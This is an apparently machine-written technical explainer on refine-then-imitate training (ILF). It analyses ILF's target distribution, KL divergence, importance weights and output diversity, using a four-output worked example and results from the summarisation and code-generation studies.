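# Refine-then-imitate training as approximate inference and reward-weighted imitation

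## How refine-then-imitate training works, and the mathematics it needs

Refine-then-imitate training improves a language model by having it imitate corrected versions of its own answers. The model answers a prompt, someone criticises the answer in ordinary prose, and a model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. The developers then fine-tune the original model on a small dataset of rewritten answers, so that it gives the rewritten answer at the first attempt. The best-documented version is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which researchers at New York University and several other institutions developed between 2022 and 2024.

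Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the more common way to train on human judgement. People mark the better of two outputs, developers fit a scoring model to those choices, and the language model then trains to score well. These marks do not record why one output was better. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, argued that a written comment carries more information per judgement. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, found that annotators working on summaries of Reddit posts took about 62 seconds to make a comparison, 183 to write a comment and 196 to write a new summary. For short texts, then, writing a critique takes almost as long as writing the right answer, so the case for critiques has to rest on what the model learns from them.

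### The procedure

Write c for the context, that is, the prompt, and πθ for the student, the model in training. One round of ILF does the following for each c:

1. The student generates a first answer x0 from c alone.
2. A person reads c and x0 and writes a critique f.
3. A refiner πψ, which may be the student itself or another model, takes in c, x0 and f and generates N candidate revisions.
4. A judge computes a reward R for each candidate, a number for how good it is. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the refinement x1.
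5. The pair (c, x1) goes into the training set. The first answer and the critique stay out.

Supervised fine-tuning then raises the student's probability of producing x1 when it sees c. A further round can start from the updated student.

Step 5 determines what the student learns. In ordinary use nobody supplies a bad draft and a critique, so the student has to get from c to a good answer directly. The 2023 summarisation paper also tried keeping the critique, by training a model to take the post and a first summary and produce the critique, then the refinement. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 26.1% of the time, against 36.0% for plain ILF. The team attributed the lower score to the harder task and said a larger dataset or better settings might close the gap.

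The theory draws the first draft, x0, from the model in training, but the summarisation experiments took it from a different model. OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-001 produced x0, the five candidate revisions and the scores. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead, because OpenAI's interface did not allow fine-tuning of text-davinci-001.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of these steps. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and it includes one example, in which the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 gives 37. The first program, x0, sorts the list and adds the first three entries, which is right for the example but wrong for any list that contains a zero or a negative number. The critique f points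 out that the code adds the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and that "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The refinement x1 adds one line before the sort, `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, which removes every number that is not positive. The training pair consists of the task description and the repaired program, without the faulty program or the critique.

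Chen and colleagues ran this on Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 beginner-level tasks, each with three unit tests that automatically check whether a program returns the right value. The student was CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. It got thirty attempts at each task, and people wrote critiques only where all thirty failed. The refiner was a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 44 programs that people had repaired by hand. It produced at least one passing revision for 61% of 128 further tasks. The team used the unit tests to select revisions. Since a program either passes or fails, they picked one passing revision per task at random, which left 78 training examples.

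Fine-tuning on those 78 examples raised the student's pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt passes all the tests, from 26% to 36% on 100 held-out tasks. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions gave 22%, and fine-tuning on human repairs gave 33%. With only 100 test tasks, the three-point lead over human repairs could be due to chance, though the 14-point lead over the benchmark's solutions is less likely to be.

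### Where it came from

The short 2022 workshop paper by Scheurer and colleagues already contained the full method of refining outputs, choosing among the refinements, and fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The researchers used 100 critiques, which they wrote themselves, and 20 revisions per summary. They chose among the revisions by measuring how close each one was to the critique in an embedding space, a numerical representation in which texts of similar meaning are near each other. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, plus or minus five points. The method section describes the procedure without a target distribution or KL divergence.

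The theory was published in 2023 in two companion papers, the summarisation paper, which used up to 5,000 critiques from hired annotators, and the code paper. Summaries from ILF beat human ones only 31.3% of the time, but the human summaries were a harder baseline than before. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time in a direct comparison. Fine-tuning on the new human summaries reached 28.9%. The paper reports this as a win for ILF, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, and in a second evaluation the same two methods scored 36.0% and 35.4%. It is safer to conclude that imitating refinements did about as well as imitating good human summaries. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, merged the two papers and gave the method one general form for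 both tasks.

After the first report and before the theory, the AI company Anthropic used the same pattern without human critics. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful replies. When one prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model complies by naming an app. The researchers then give the model a fixed instruction to point out what is harmful in its reply, and another to rewrite the reply. In the revision, the model advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. The researchers pair the original prompt with the revision, discard the critique, and fine-tune on the result.

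Unlike ILF, the *Constitutional AI* pipeline uses the model itself as the critic, guided by a short list of written principles. It also revises the same reply several times in sequence, with a randomly drawn principle at each pass, and trains on the final version, whereas ILF draws several revisions in parallel and keeps one. According to Bai and colleagues, this stage shifts the model's replies in the right direction, so the reinforcement learning that follows needs less exploration.

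### A model as a distribution over strings

The theory of ILF treats a language model as a probability distribution. A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a string x made of tokens w₁ to wₙ gives the probability of the whole string:

π(x | c) = π(w₁ | c) × π(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × π(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

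The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so training moves probability from some answers to others. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs because the model samples its answers from these probabilities.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

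KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

KL(P, Q) is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The order matters because the average is over outputs from P. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(P, Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q, P) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

In training, the two distributions are the target p*, which the student should match, and the student πθ. Forward KL, KL(p*, πθ), averages over the target's outputs. It grows without limit as the student's probability for something the target produces approaches zero, so it pushes the student to cover everything in the target. Reverse KL, KL(πθ, p*), averages over the student's own outputs and penalizes it for producing what the target would not. A student that cannot match the target exactly tends to spread its probability too widely under forward KL and to cover only one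 part of the target under reverse KL.

### Why minimising forward KL is supervised learning

ILF uses the forward direction. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p*, πθ) = Σₓ p*(x) log p*(x) − Σₓ p*(x) log πθ(x | c)

The first sum does not contain the student at all, so no change to the student can affect it. Minimising the KL divergence comes down to minimising the remaining term, −Σₓ p*(x) log πθ(x | c), which is the cross-entropy between target and student. With samples from p* in hand, one estimates it by averaging −log πθ(x | c) over them. That average is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning: show the model an example and raise the probability it gives to that example. So fine-tuning on a dataset always minimises a forward KL divergence to whatever distribution the dataset came from. (Anyone who checks the 2023 summarisation paper will find its last formula without the minus sign.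 The merged paper has it.)

### Importance sampling

The trouble is that nobody can draw samples from p*. ILF's target gives more probability to outputs with higher reward, and there is no way to sample from such a distribution directly when the outputs are all possible strings. Importance sampling is the standard way round this. One draws from a different distribution q, the proposal, and corrects for the swap with a weight. For any quantity h(x),

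Σₓ p*(x) h(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [ p*(x) / q(x) ] × h(x)

The ratio p*(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. It gives more weight to outputs that q produces less often than p* does, and less weight to outputs that q produces more often.

To apply the correction to the two coins, suppose the fair coin is the target and we can toss only the biased one. A hundred tosses give about 90 heads and 10 tails. Each head gets the weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each tail gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted totals are then about 50 each, as expected from a fair coin. But the ten tails make up half the total weight, so one tail more or fewer changes the estimate noticeably. The estimate is steady only when q is close to the target, and it fails when q never produces an outcome that the target does.

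In ILF, h(x) is log πθ(x | c), and the proposal q is the whole chain of first answer, critique and revision. The critiques are meant to steer the samples towards high reward and so bring q closer to p*. ILF can sample from q but cannot compute q(x), so the ILF papers assume it is roughly constant.

### The question, and an example to test it on

The method can be understood as a way to make better training data. On this view, the critique helps a model write an answer it would rarely have produced unaided, the judge discards the failures, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on what remains. The 2022 report needed nothing beyond this account. Even the merged paper acknowledges that its final objective equals supervised learning on the best refinements, and that language feedback "simply allows us easier access to these refinements".

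The later papers make the stronger claim that the procedure approximates a distribution the researchers can write down in advance. The summarisation paper adds a second derivation in terms of variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution with one that is easier to handle. If the claim is right, the theory should predict how often the trained student gives each of several answers, including equally good ones. Chen and colleagues drew one such testable consequence in 2024. They contrast reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the highest reward, with ILF, which should leave the model with a diverse set of good outputs. Is ILF a heuristic for making better data or an approximation to a well-defined inference problem, and does the answer predict anything that the recipe alone does not?

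A small invented case makes the checking easier. One prompt has exactly four possible outputs:

| Output | Description | Reward R | Base model π0 | Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | partly right | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | right, plain style | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| D | right, odd style | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The base model π0 is the model before this training. The refiner column gives the probability of each output after revision, averaged over first answers and critiques. A constant β, here 2, sets how strongly the target favours high reward. C and D earn the same reward, but the base model almost never produces D, while the refiner produces it half the time. The judge's scores therefore cannot explain any preference the student develops between them.

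## The target distribution

ILF starts from a formula for what the student ought to produce. Scheurer and colleagues give it as

p*(x1 | c) ∝ exp(βR(x1 | c))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One computes exp(βR) for every possible output and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Training then looks for the student that minimises the forward KL divergence from this target, averaged over contexts:

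minimise over θ: E_c [ KL(p*(· | c), πθ(· | c)) ]

In the four-output example, with β = 2, the exponentials are 1 for A, 2.72 for B and 7.39 for both C and D. They sum to 18.5, so the target is A 0.05, B 0.15, C 0.40, D 0.40. C and D get equal shares because the formula uses only the reward, so the base model's nine-to-one preference for C over D has no effect.

### Maximising reward under a KL penalty

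Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has a second term besides the reward. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the model π maximises

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) R(x) − (1/β) KL(π, π0)

A small β makes departures from π0 expensive, and a large β makes them cheap. The best π has a closed form, which takes three steps to find. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

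J(π) = (1/β) Σₓ π(x) log [ π0(x) exp(βR(x)) / π(x) ]

Now let Z = Σₓ π0(x) exp(βR(x)), and let p(x) = π0(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution as long as Z is finite. Substituting Z p(x) for the numerator gives

J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π, p)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals p. So the best policy is p itself, the base model tilted by the reward:

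p(x | c) ∝ π0(x | c) exp(βR(x | c))

This result is standard, and recent work on language models often uses it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same identity and states the condition on Z explicitly. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) targets the same tilted distribution, but samples from it at inference time instead of training the model towards it.

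In the example, Z is 2.15 and the target is A 0.28, B 0.38, C 0.31, D 0.03. The base model has an average reward of 0.25 and no penalty, so its J is 0.25. A model that always answered C would get the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the base model would be 2.41, so its J would be −0.20. The target has an average reward of 0.53 and a penalty of 0.15, so its J is 0.38. It leaves two thirds of its probability on answers that are not fully right, because at β = 2 moving more probability to fully right answers would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

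C and D keep their nine-to-one ratio because both get the same factor of 7.39. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses this property to study how reward training makes models follow hints. Rewarding one answer adds a fixed amount to its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it) and leaves the ratios between the other answers' probabilities unchanged.

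### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), the first two of whom later worked on ILF, explained the purpose of the penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-reward string, or spreads its probability only over strings tied for the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse, and list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers had seen it as falling fluency and diversity. Better exploration or a better reward does not prevent it. Even if the judge were perfect and one summary really were the best, a model that could write only that summary would have lost most of what made it a language model, including any usable estimate of its own uncertainty.

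With the penalty, the problem becomes one of updating beliefs. In Bayesian inference, one starts with a prior distribution, multiplies it by how well each possibility accounts for the evidence, and renormalises to get the posterior. Here the prior is the base model π0, the evidence enters through exp(βR), and the posterior is the tilted distribution. (Korbak and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β in the notation here.)

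Their appendix makes this literal with a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(R(x)) for an output x, which requires rewards of zero or less. If R(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, exp(R(x)) is that probability, and the posterior is the distribution of what the base model would write given that the text is inoffensive. Rewards between 0 and 1 also work, because subtracting 1 from all of them makes them zero or less without changing the relative probabilities of outputs.

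On this account, aligning a model means choosing a target distribution and then getting the model close to it. Korbak and colleagues call these steps modelling and inference, and point out that each can go wrong separately. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β.

ILF's formula lacks one factor that theirs has, the prior π0(x | c). This is equivalent to using a flat prior, which treats every string as equally plausible before the judge looks at it. The same derivation with a constant in place of π0 shows that ILF's p* maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading probability as widely as possible. That is harmless with four outputs, but language models choose among far more.

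### What the missing prior costs

Chen and colleagues define the model's outputs as all finite sequences of tokens, of which there are infinitely many. The reward is 0 or 1 in the code experiments and a probability in the summarisation experiments, so it is never negative, and every sequence contributes at least exp(0) = 1 to the normalising sum. The sum is therefore infinite, and p* as written is not a probability distribution.

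Using the base model as the prior removes the difficulty. Its probabilities sum to one, and with rewards of at most 1 the tilt multiplies each probability by at most exp(β), so Z is at most exp(β).

Limiting the length of the strings makes the sum finite. Scheurer and colleagues asked their annotators for summaries of at most 48 tokens, which is a natural limit for this task. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴⁸, or roughly exp(519), strings of that length, and almost all of them are gibberish.

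Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that good outputs earn reward 1 and bad ones 0. Then

P(good) / P(bad) = (number of good strings / number of bad strings) × exp(β)

If the gap between good and bad is some other amount Δ, the last factor is exp(βΔ). Good outputs are more likely in total than bad ones only if βΔ exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of bad strings per good string. The number of good summaries of a Reddit post is unknown, but a generous guess is ten acceptable choices at each of the 48 positions, or 10⁴⁸ good summaries. With Δ = 1 and β = 2, a draw from p* would then be a good summary about once in 10¹⁷⁷ tries. Even odds would require a β of about 409.

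A β that large also causes a problem, because the summarisation judge returns a graded score. At β = 409, a summary that scores 0.99 is about sixty times as likely as one that scores 0.98. The judge in those experiments was a language model answering a yes-or-no question about whether the revision incorporates the feedback, and the second decimal place of its score probably carries little information. So no β works well, because a moderate one gives noise and one large enough to suppress the noise makes the target depend on tiny differences in the judge's scores.

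Unit tests avoid this, because all passing programs tie at reward 1 and a large β spreads the probability evenly over them. But an even spread is an odd target. Python ignores whatever follows a # sign on a line, so a correct program stays correct with any comment attached, even random text. Within any length limit, vastly more correct programs are padded with nonsense than are tidy. Even with a perfect judge and an unlimited β, the typical draw from ILF's target is therefore a working function followed by meaningless text.

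The formula can be defended if R measures quality in full and gives gibberish a hugely negative reward, which amounts to putting the prior inside the reward. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) also moves probability terms into the reward, in order to speed up sampling. It rewrites a tilted distribution over a large model as one over a small model by adding (1/β) log(large model's probability / small model's probability) to the reward. By the same algebra, ILF's target is the tilted base model with the reward R − (1/β) log π0(x | c). Leaving out the prior therefore gives every output a bonus of −(1/β) log π0(x | c), which is larger for outputs the base model is less likely to produce. In the example, D's bonus is 2.30, on top of its reward of 1, and C's bonus is 1.20.

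*Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes "prior smoothing", which raises the base model's probabilities in the target to a power between 0 (no prior) and 1 (the full prior). With a power of one half, the example gives A 0.15, B 0.29, C 0.42, D 0.14, so C is three times as likely as D. Smoothing helps with answers the base model undervalues, but over long strings a power close to 0 makes gibberish likely again. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also raises the base model's probabilities to a power before tilting them, to separate the effect of the task reward from the gains a model makes by becoming more confident in answers it already prefers.

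None of this harmed ILF's experiments, because the student never trained on random strings. All its training examples came from a refiner that writes fluent text. But whatever keeps the outputs sensible is acting as a prior, and the stated target omits that prior.

### The prior comes back through the refiner

The appendix of the summarisation paper contains a second derivation, and there a prior does appear. Scheurer and colleagues introduce a variable that equals 1 when an output is of high quality, and set its probability proportional to exp(βR). (They write exp(R/β) at this point, with β as a temperature.) Through a lower bound on the probability of high quality they arrive at a distribution for the student to imitate:

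q(x1 | c) ∝ Σ over x0, f of π_old(x0 | c) p(f | c, x0) π_old(x1 | c, x0, f) exp(βR(c, x0, f, x1))

Here π_old is the model from the previous round, which writes the first answer x0 and revises it using the critique f. If the reward depends only on the final output, exp(βR) factors out of the sum, and the remaining sum is the probability that drafting, criticising and revising will end in x1. The target is therefore the refiner's output distribution, averaged over drafts and critiques and reweighted by exp(βR). The averaged distribution plays the role that π0 plays in KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

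Using the refiner's column from the example as the prior gives the third row below.

| Target at β = 2 | A (wrong) | B (partly right) | C (right, plain) | D (right, odd) | C to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior (ILF's main text) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 to 1 |
| Base model as prior (KL-penalised RL) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 9 to 1 |
| Refiner as prior (ILF's appendix) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2 to 5 |

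The rewards and β are the same in all three rows. The paper's main text and appendix therefore give different predictions for how often a student should answer in the odd style. If the refiner favors the odd style, the appendix target does too, however the judge scores it.

The appendix also changes priors partway through. It first assumes that the student writes x1 directly from c and that the output is then good or bad. Bayes' rule then gives π_old(x1 | c) exp(βR), the KL-penalised target with the current student as prior. The derivation later replaces this process with one of draft, critique and revision. The two priors agree only if revising an answer yields each output as often as answering directly does, in which case the critiques would be pointless. Scheurer and colleagues justify the switch by arguing that informative feedback makes x1 better than x0. That is a good reason to prefer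 the refiner's outputs as training data, but it does not show that they follow the posterior the derivation began with.

### Does ILF aim at more variety than reinforcement learning?

The summarisation paper already contained the contrast between reinforcement learning's single best policy and ILF's varied set of good outputs. In the merged paper, Chen and colleagues weakened the wording slightly, to outputs that achieve high rewards "on average".

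The contrast holds for reinforcement learning that only maximises reward. In the example, any mixture of C and D is then optimal, including one that never produces D, so the objective does not favour variety. But developers of language models generally had the KL penalty in mind, and with it the optimum is a distribution, as Korbak and colleagues had pointed out the year before. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) state in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that, at the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, two equally correct answers keep the ratio they had in the base model. ILF's main-text target would give more variety, since it gives equally good answers equal shares, but it cannot be normalised.

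In practice, KL-penalised training produces less varied outputs than its optimum would. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) states the penalised objective for training with automatic checkers and cites several studies in which such training made models' outputs less diverse.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues set up a toy problem with 100 actions, in which two separate blocks of 25 earned the same reward. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, covered both blocks at every positive strength of the penalty they tried. They then used GRPO with a penalty to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. Across 64 answers per graph, however, this model used relatively few kinds of route. Adding a reward for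 variety raised the number considerably.

Researchers disagree about why diversity falls. Some training leaves out the KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, while including it preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points to implementation. A correct estimate of the KL divergence can still produce a biased training signal, depending on how developers use it, and biased signals can lead to collapse.

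Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the divergence, since reverse KL lets a student concentrate on part of its target and miss the rest. They define a target that removes wrong answers and keeps the base model's proportions among the right ones, which in the example would give C 0.90 and D 0.10. They train towards it with divergences ranging from reverse KL to forward KL. Their method had better coverage than all the earlier methods on a formal theorem-proving benchmark. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) similarly reports one solution style under a reverse-KL objective and several under a forward-KL one.

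These results support a narrower version of ILF's claim. ILF fits its student by forward KL, so it may well preserve more of the variety in its target than reinforcement learning does of the variety in its own target. But this advantage comes from the fitting method, and Kruszewski and colleagues obtained it with a target that keeps the base model as the prior.

However, the refiner could make the student's answers less varied. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which the student learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. They prove that the optimal self-distilled student favours answers that the solution makes more probable over other equally correct answers. On the path-finding task, the self-distilled model was the least varied of all and failed completely on graphs that needed less common routes. The theorem does not directly apply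 to ILF, whose refiner sees a critique instead of a solution and whose objective is different. But the mechanism is similar. If critics keep asking for the same kind of fix, the refiner will keep producing the same kind of answer, and the student will learn to do the same.

ILF's experiments do not settle the matter. Chen and colleagues report that their student solved 68% of tasks when it had ten attempts, nearly twice its single-attempt rate, so its attempts do differ. But the gain does not show whether the programs differ in approach or only in which ones contain a mistake, and they compare ILF only with other refiners and other forms of supervised fine-tuning.

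### Is it Bayesian inference in the way RLHF is?

Scheurer and colleagues also present ILF as Bayesian inference, similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and cite Korbak and colleagues for the comparison. The same passage contains their claim about variety, but no single form of reinforcement learning makes both claims true. The claim about variety requires plain reward maximisation, while the Bayesian claim requires the KL-penalised kind, whose optimum is already a distribution over good and less good outputs.

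Of the two claims, the Bayesian one holds up better, provided the appendix is taken as the statement of the theory. The target there has the right form, a prior multiplied by exp(βR), and it has an advantage over the KL-penalised version. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proves that a reverse-KL penalty confines the trained model to outputs that the base model can already produce. In the example, the penalty keeps the probability of D at 0.03 although D is fully correct. The refiner can raise that probability because it receives a critic's feedback on what was wrong with A.

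ILF's prior comes from the whole process of drafting, criticising and revising, which includes a person. In RLHF the prior is a fixed model, and the penalty measures how far the trained model has moved from it. ILF's target has no term that keeps the student near its base model, so if the refiner drifts, the target drifts too. To predict how often the student will answer D, a developer needs the refiner's probabilities averaged over every draft and critique, and ILF has no way to compute this average.

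## Sampling from critiques and revisions

Since nobody can sample from the target, ILF takes its training examples from the chain of first answer, critique and revision. Scheurer and colleagues write the probability that this chain ends in a given revision as

q(x1 | c) = Σ over x0, f of πθ(x0 | c) p(f | c, x0) πψ(x1 | c, x0, f)

πθ(x0 | c) is the student's probability of writing the draft x0, p(f | c, x0) is the probability that the critic responds to that draft with the comment f, and πψ(x1 | c, x0, f) is the refiner's probability of turning the draft and comment into x1. Their product is the probability of producing x1 through that particular draft and comment. Many drafts and comments can lead to the same revision, so the formula sums this product over all of them.

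Each probability in the refiner column of the four-output example is a sum of this kind. The base model drafts A 60% of the time, B 30%, and C or D the other 10%. Suppose critiques lead to D for 55% of A drafts, 45% of B drafts, and 35% of drafts that were already right (C or D). Then D has probability 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.50, as in the table.

Nobody can evaluate the sum for real text because it has a term for every possible draft paired with every possible comment. The probabilities of the drafts and revisions can be computed because language models write them. But a person writes the comment, and there is no formula for how likely an annotator is to write a particular one. A developer could estimate q(x1) by collecting many critiques of many drafts for the same prompt and averaging the refiner's probability of x1 over them. ILF collects one critique per prompt, so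 its developers can sample from q but don't know how probable each sample was.

### Treating q as constant

The importance weight p*(x1)/q(x1) requires that probability. Scheurer and colleagues get round the problem by assuming that q(x1) is constant, which they take to imply that "our samples are all equally good due to the high quality of human feedback". In the merged paper, Chen and colleagues assume for the same reason that it is "relatively constant". A constant q cancels when one normalises the weights, so the weight of revision i out of N becomes

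wᵢ = exp(βR(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(βR(xⱼ))

This justification confuses how often the chain produces an output, q(x1), with how good the output is, R(x1). Excellent critiques could make every revision good without making every revision equally probable. In the example, C and D both earn the full reward, yet the refiner produces D two and a half times as often as C. Real strings differ far more in probability. If the tokens of one 48-token summary are on average 10% more probable than those of another, the refiner is about a hundred times as likely to write the first.

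The sampled revisions also varied in quality, since the summarisation team got better summaries by picking the highest-scoring of five than by picking one at random.

The consequence of the assumption follows in two lines. Suppose one draws many revisions from q and weights each by exp(βR). The weighted training loss then settles at

−Σₓ q(x) exp(βR(x)) log πθ(x | c) / Σₓ q(x) exp(βR(x))

This is the cross-entropy between the student and the distribution proportional to q(x) exp(βR(x)), so minimising it fits the student to that distribution instead of p*. In the example, that distribution is the refiner-as-prior target from ILF's appendix, which gives C probability 0.25 and D probability 0.64. Training without the weights therefore follows the theory in the appendix instead of the one in the main text, whichever the developers intended.

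The code study gets a similar result with a different method. Chen and colleagues build two filters into the proposal, starting the chain only from drafts that fail the unit tests and keeping only revisions that pass. Every remaining sample then has reward 1, so exp(βR) is the same for all samples and β has no effect on the result. The student fits the refiner's distribution restricted to passing programs. In the example, that distribution gives C 0.29 and D 0.71, which is still a ratio of two to five. ILF's selection step, which keeps one revision per prompt, also preserves this ratio as long as the judge scores C and D equally and the developers break ties at random.

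### What the correct weights would do

For comparison, we can take the base model as the prior, as KL-penalised reinforcement learning does, and compute the weights that would correct for sampling from the refiner. Both weight columns below average 1 over draws from the refiner.

| Output | Refiner q | ILF's weight, from exp(βR) | What the student learns | Target with base prior | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
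| A (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 2.79 |
| B (partly right) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1.89 |
| C (right, plain) | 0.20 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.54 |
| D (right, odd) | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

ILF weights C and D alike, but the true weight of each C is about 22 times that of each D. Half the refiner's samples are D, yet together they should carry only about 3% of the total weight. Wrong answers (A) have the largest true weights, because the target at β = 2 still gives A more than a quarter of its probability and the refiner seldom produces it.

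Changing the target does not make the constant-q assumption correct. With the flat target from ILF's main text, restricted to these four outputs, the true weights are 0.54, 0.73, 2.00 and 0.80. C should still count 2.5 times as much as D, to correct for the refiner's preference.

Even correct weights have a cost, which the effective sample size measures. This is the number of direct draws from the target that would give roughly as steady an estimate as the weighted draws. As a share of the draws taken, it is

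1 / Σₓ [ p(x)² / q(x) ]

where p is the target. The share is 1 when q matches the target, and it shrinks when a few samples carry most of the weight. For the base-prior target and the refiner's samples it is about 51%, so a hundred refinements are worth about 51 draws from the target. At β = 10 it drops to about 26%, because nearly all of the target's probability is then on C, which the refiner produces one time in five.

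The same calculation shows when critiques bring the samples closer to the target, which was the reason for using them:

| Source of samples | Target with base prior | Flat target (ILF's main text) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% | 6% |
| Refiner | 51% | 80% |

With the base model as prior, sampling from the base model and weighting the samples by reward works slightly better than using critiques. With the flat target, critiques help enormously. Most of the difference comes from D, which is rare under the first target but counts fully under the flat one. The case for critiques as a proposal therefore depends on wanting the student to give answers that the base model hardly ever gives.

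### What critiques add

Developers usually do want that. Weighting can only redistribute emphasis among outputs that turn up, and the base model produces D once in a hundred attempts. Thirty draws from it contain no D about 74% of the time. Two draws from the refiner contain at least one D 75% of the time. (Self-taught reasoning methods get a similar effect by showing the model the correct answer as a hint.)

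The 2023 code study tested this on tasks that the base model seemed unable to do. CodeGen-Mono failed all thirty attempts on 321 of the 974 tasks, so ordinary sampling had produced nothing to train on for those tasks. Thirty failures do not prove that the model can't solve a task, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail thirty times in a row about 4% of the time.

For each such task an annotator picked a failing program that looked easy to fix, wrote a critique, and repaired the program with as few edits as possible. This took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. The team discarded critiques that were wrong and repairs that failed the tests or changed too much, which left 195 sets of program, critique and repair.

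Chen and colleagues then tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They gave CodeGen-Mono a failing program with its critique and one worked example, and measured how often at least one of ten revisions passed. The rate was 13.8% with the right critiques and 4.0% when they shuffled the critiques among the programs. The model, programs and prompt format stayed the same, so the difference comes from the content of the critiques.

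Before fine-tuning, however, the model repaired only 2% of programs per attempt. The fine-tuned refiner repaired 19%, and over thirty attempts it produced at least one passing revision for 61% of tasks. The team reports the shuffling test only for the model before fine-tuning, so the 61% reflects both the critiques and the practice at repairing code.

The full results for the student add pass@10, the rate at which at least one of ten attempts passes, and two runs without human critics:

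| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF: human critiques, refiner's revisions | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and revisions, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's critiques and revisions, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

Chen and colleagues report that the ILF result used 122 critiques, 44 for training the refiner and 78 for the student's examples. That count omits the critiques the refiner received for the 50 tasks it failed to solve, which bring the total to 172.

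InstructGPT, here OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was a poor critic. In a sample of 50 critiques from each source, people's critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. In 14% of its critiques, InstructGPT found nothing to fix in a program that had failed its tests, and 8% were irrelevant. Using InstructGPT on up to 200 tasks helped a little but did not close the gap. But InstructGPT replaced both the critic and the refiner in these runs, and its revisions were often right even when its critiques were not, so the lower scores do not measure the value of human critiques alone.

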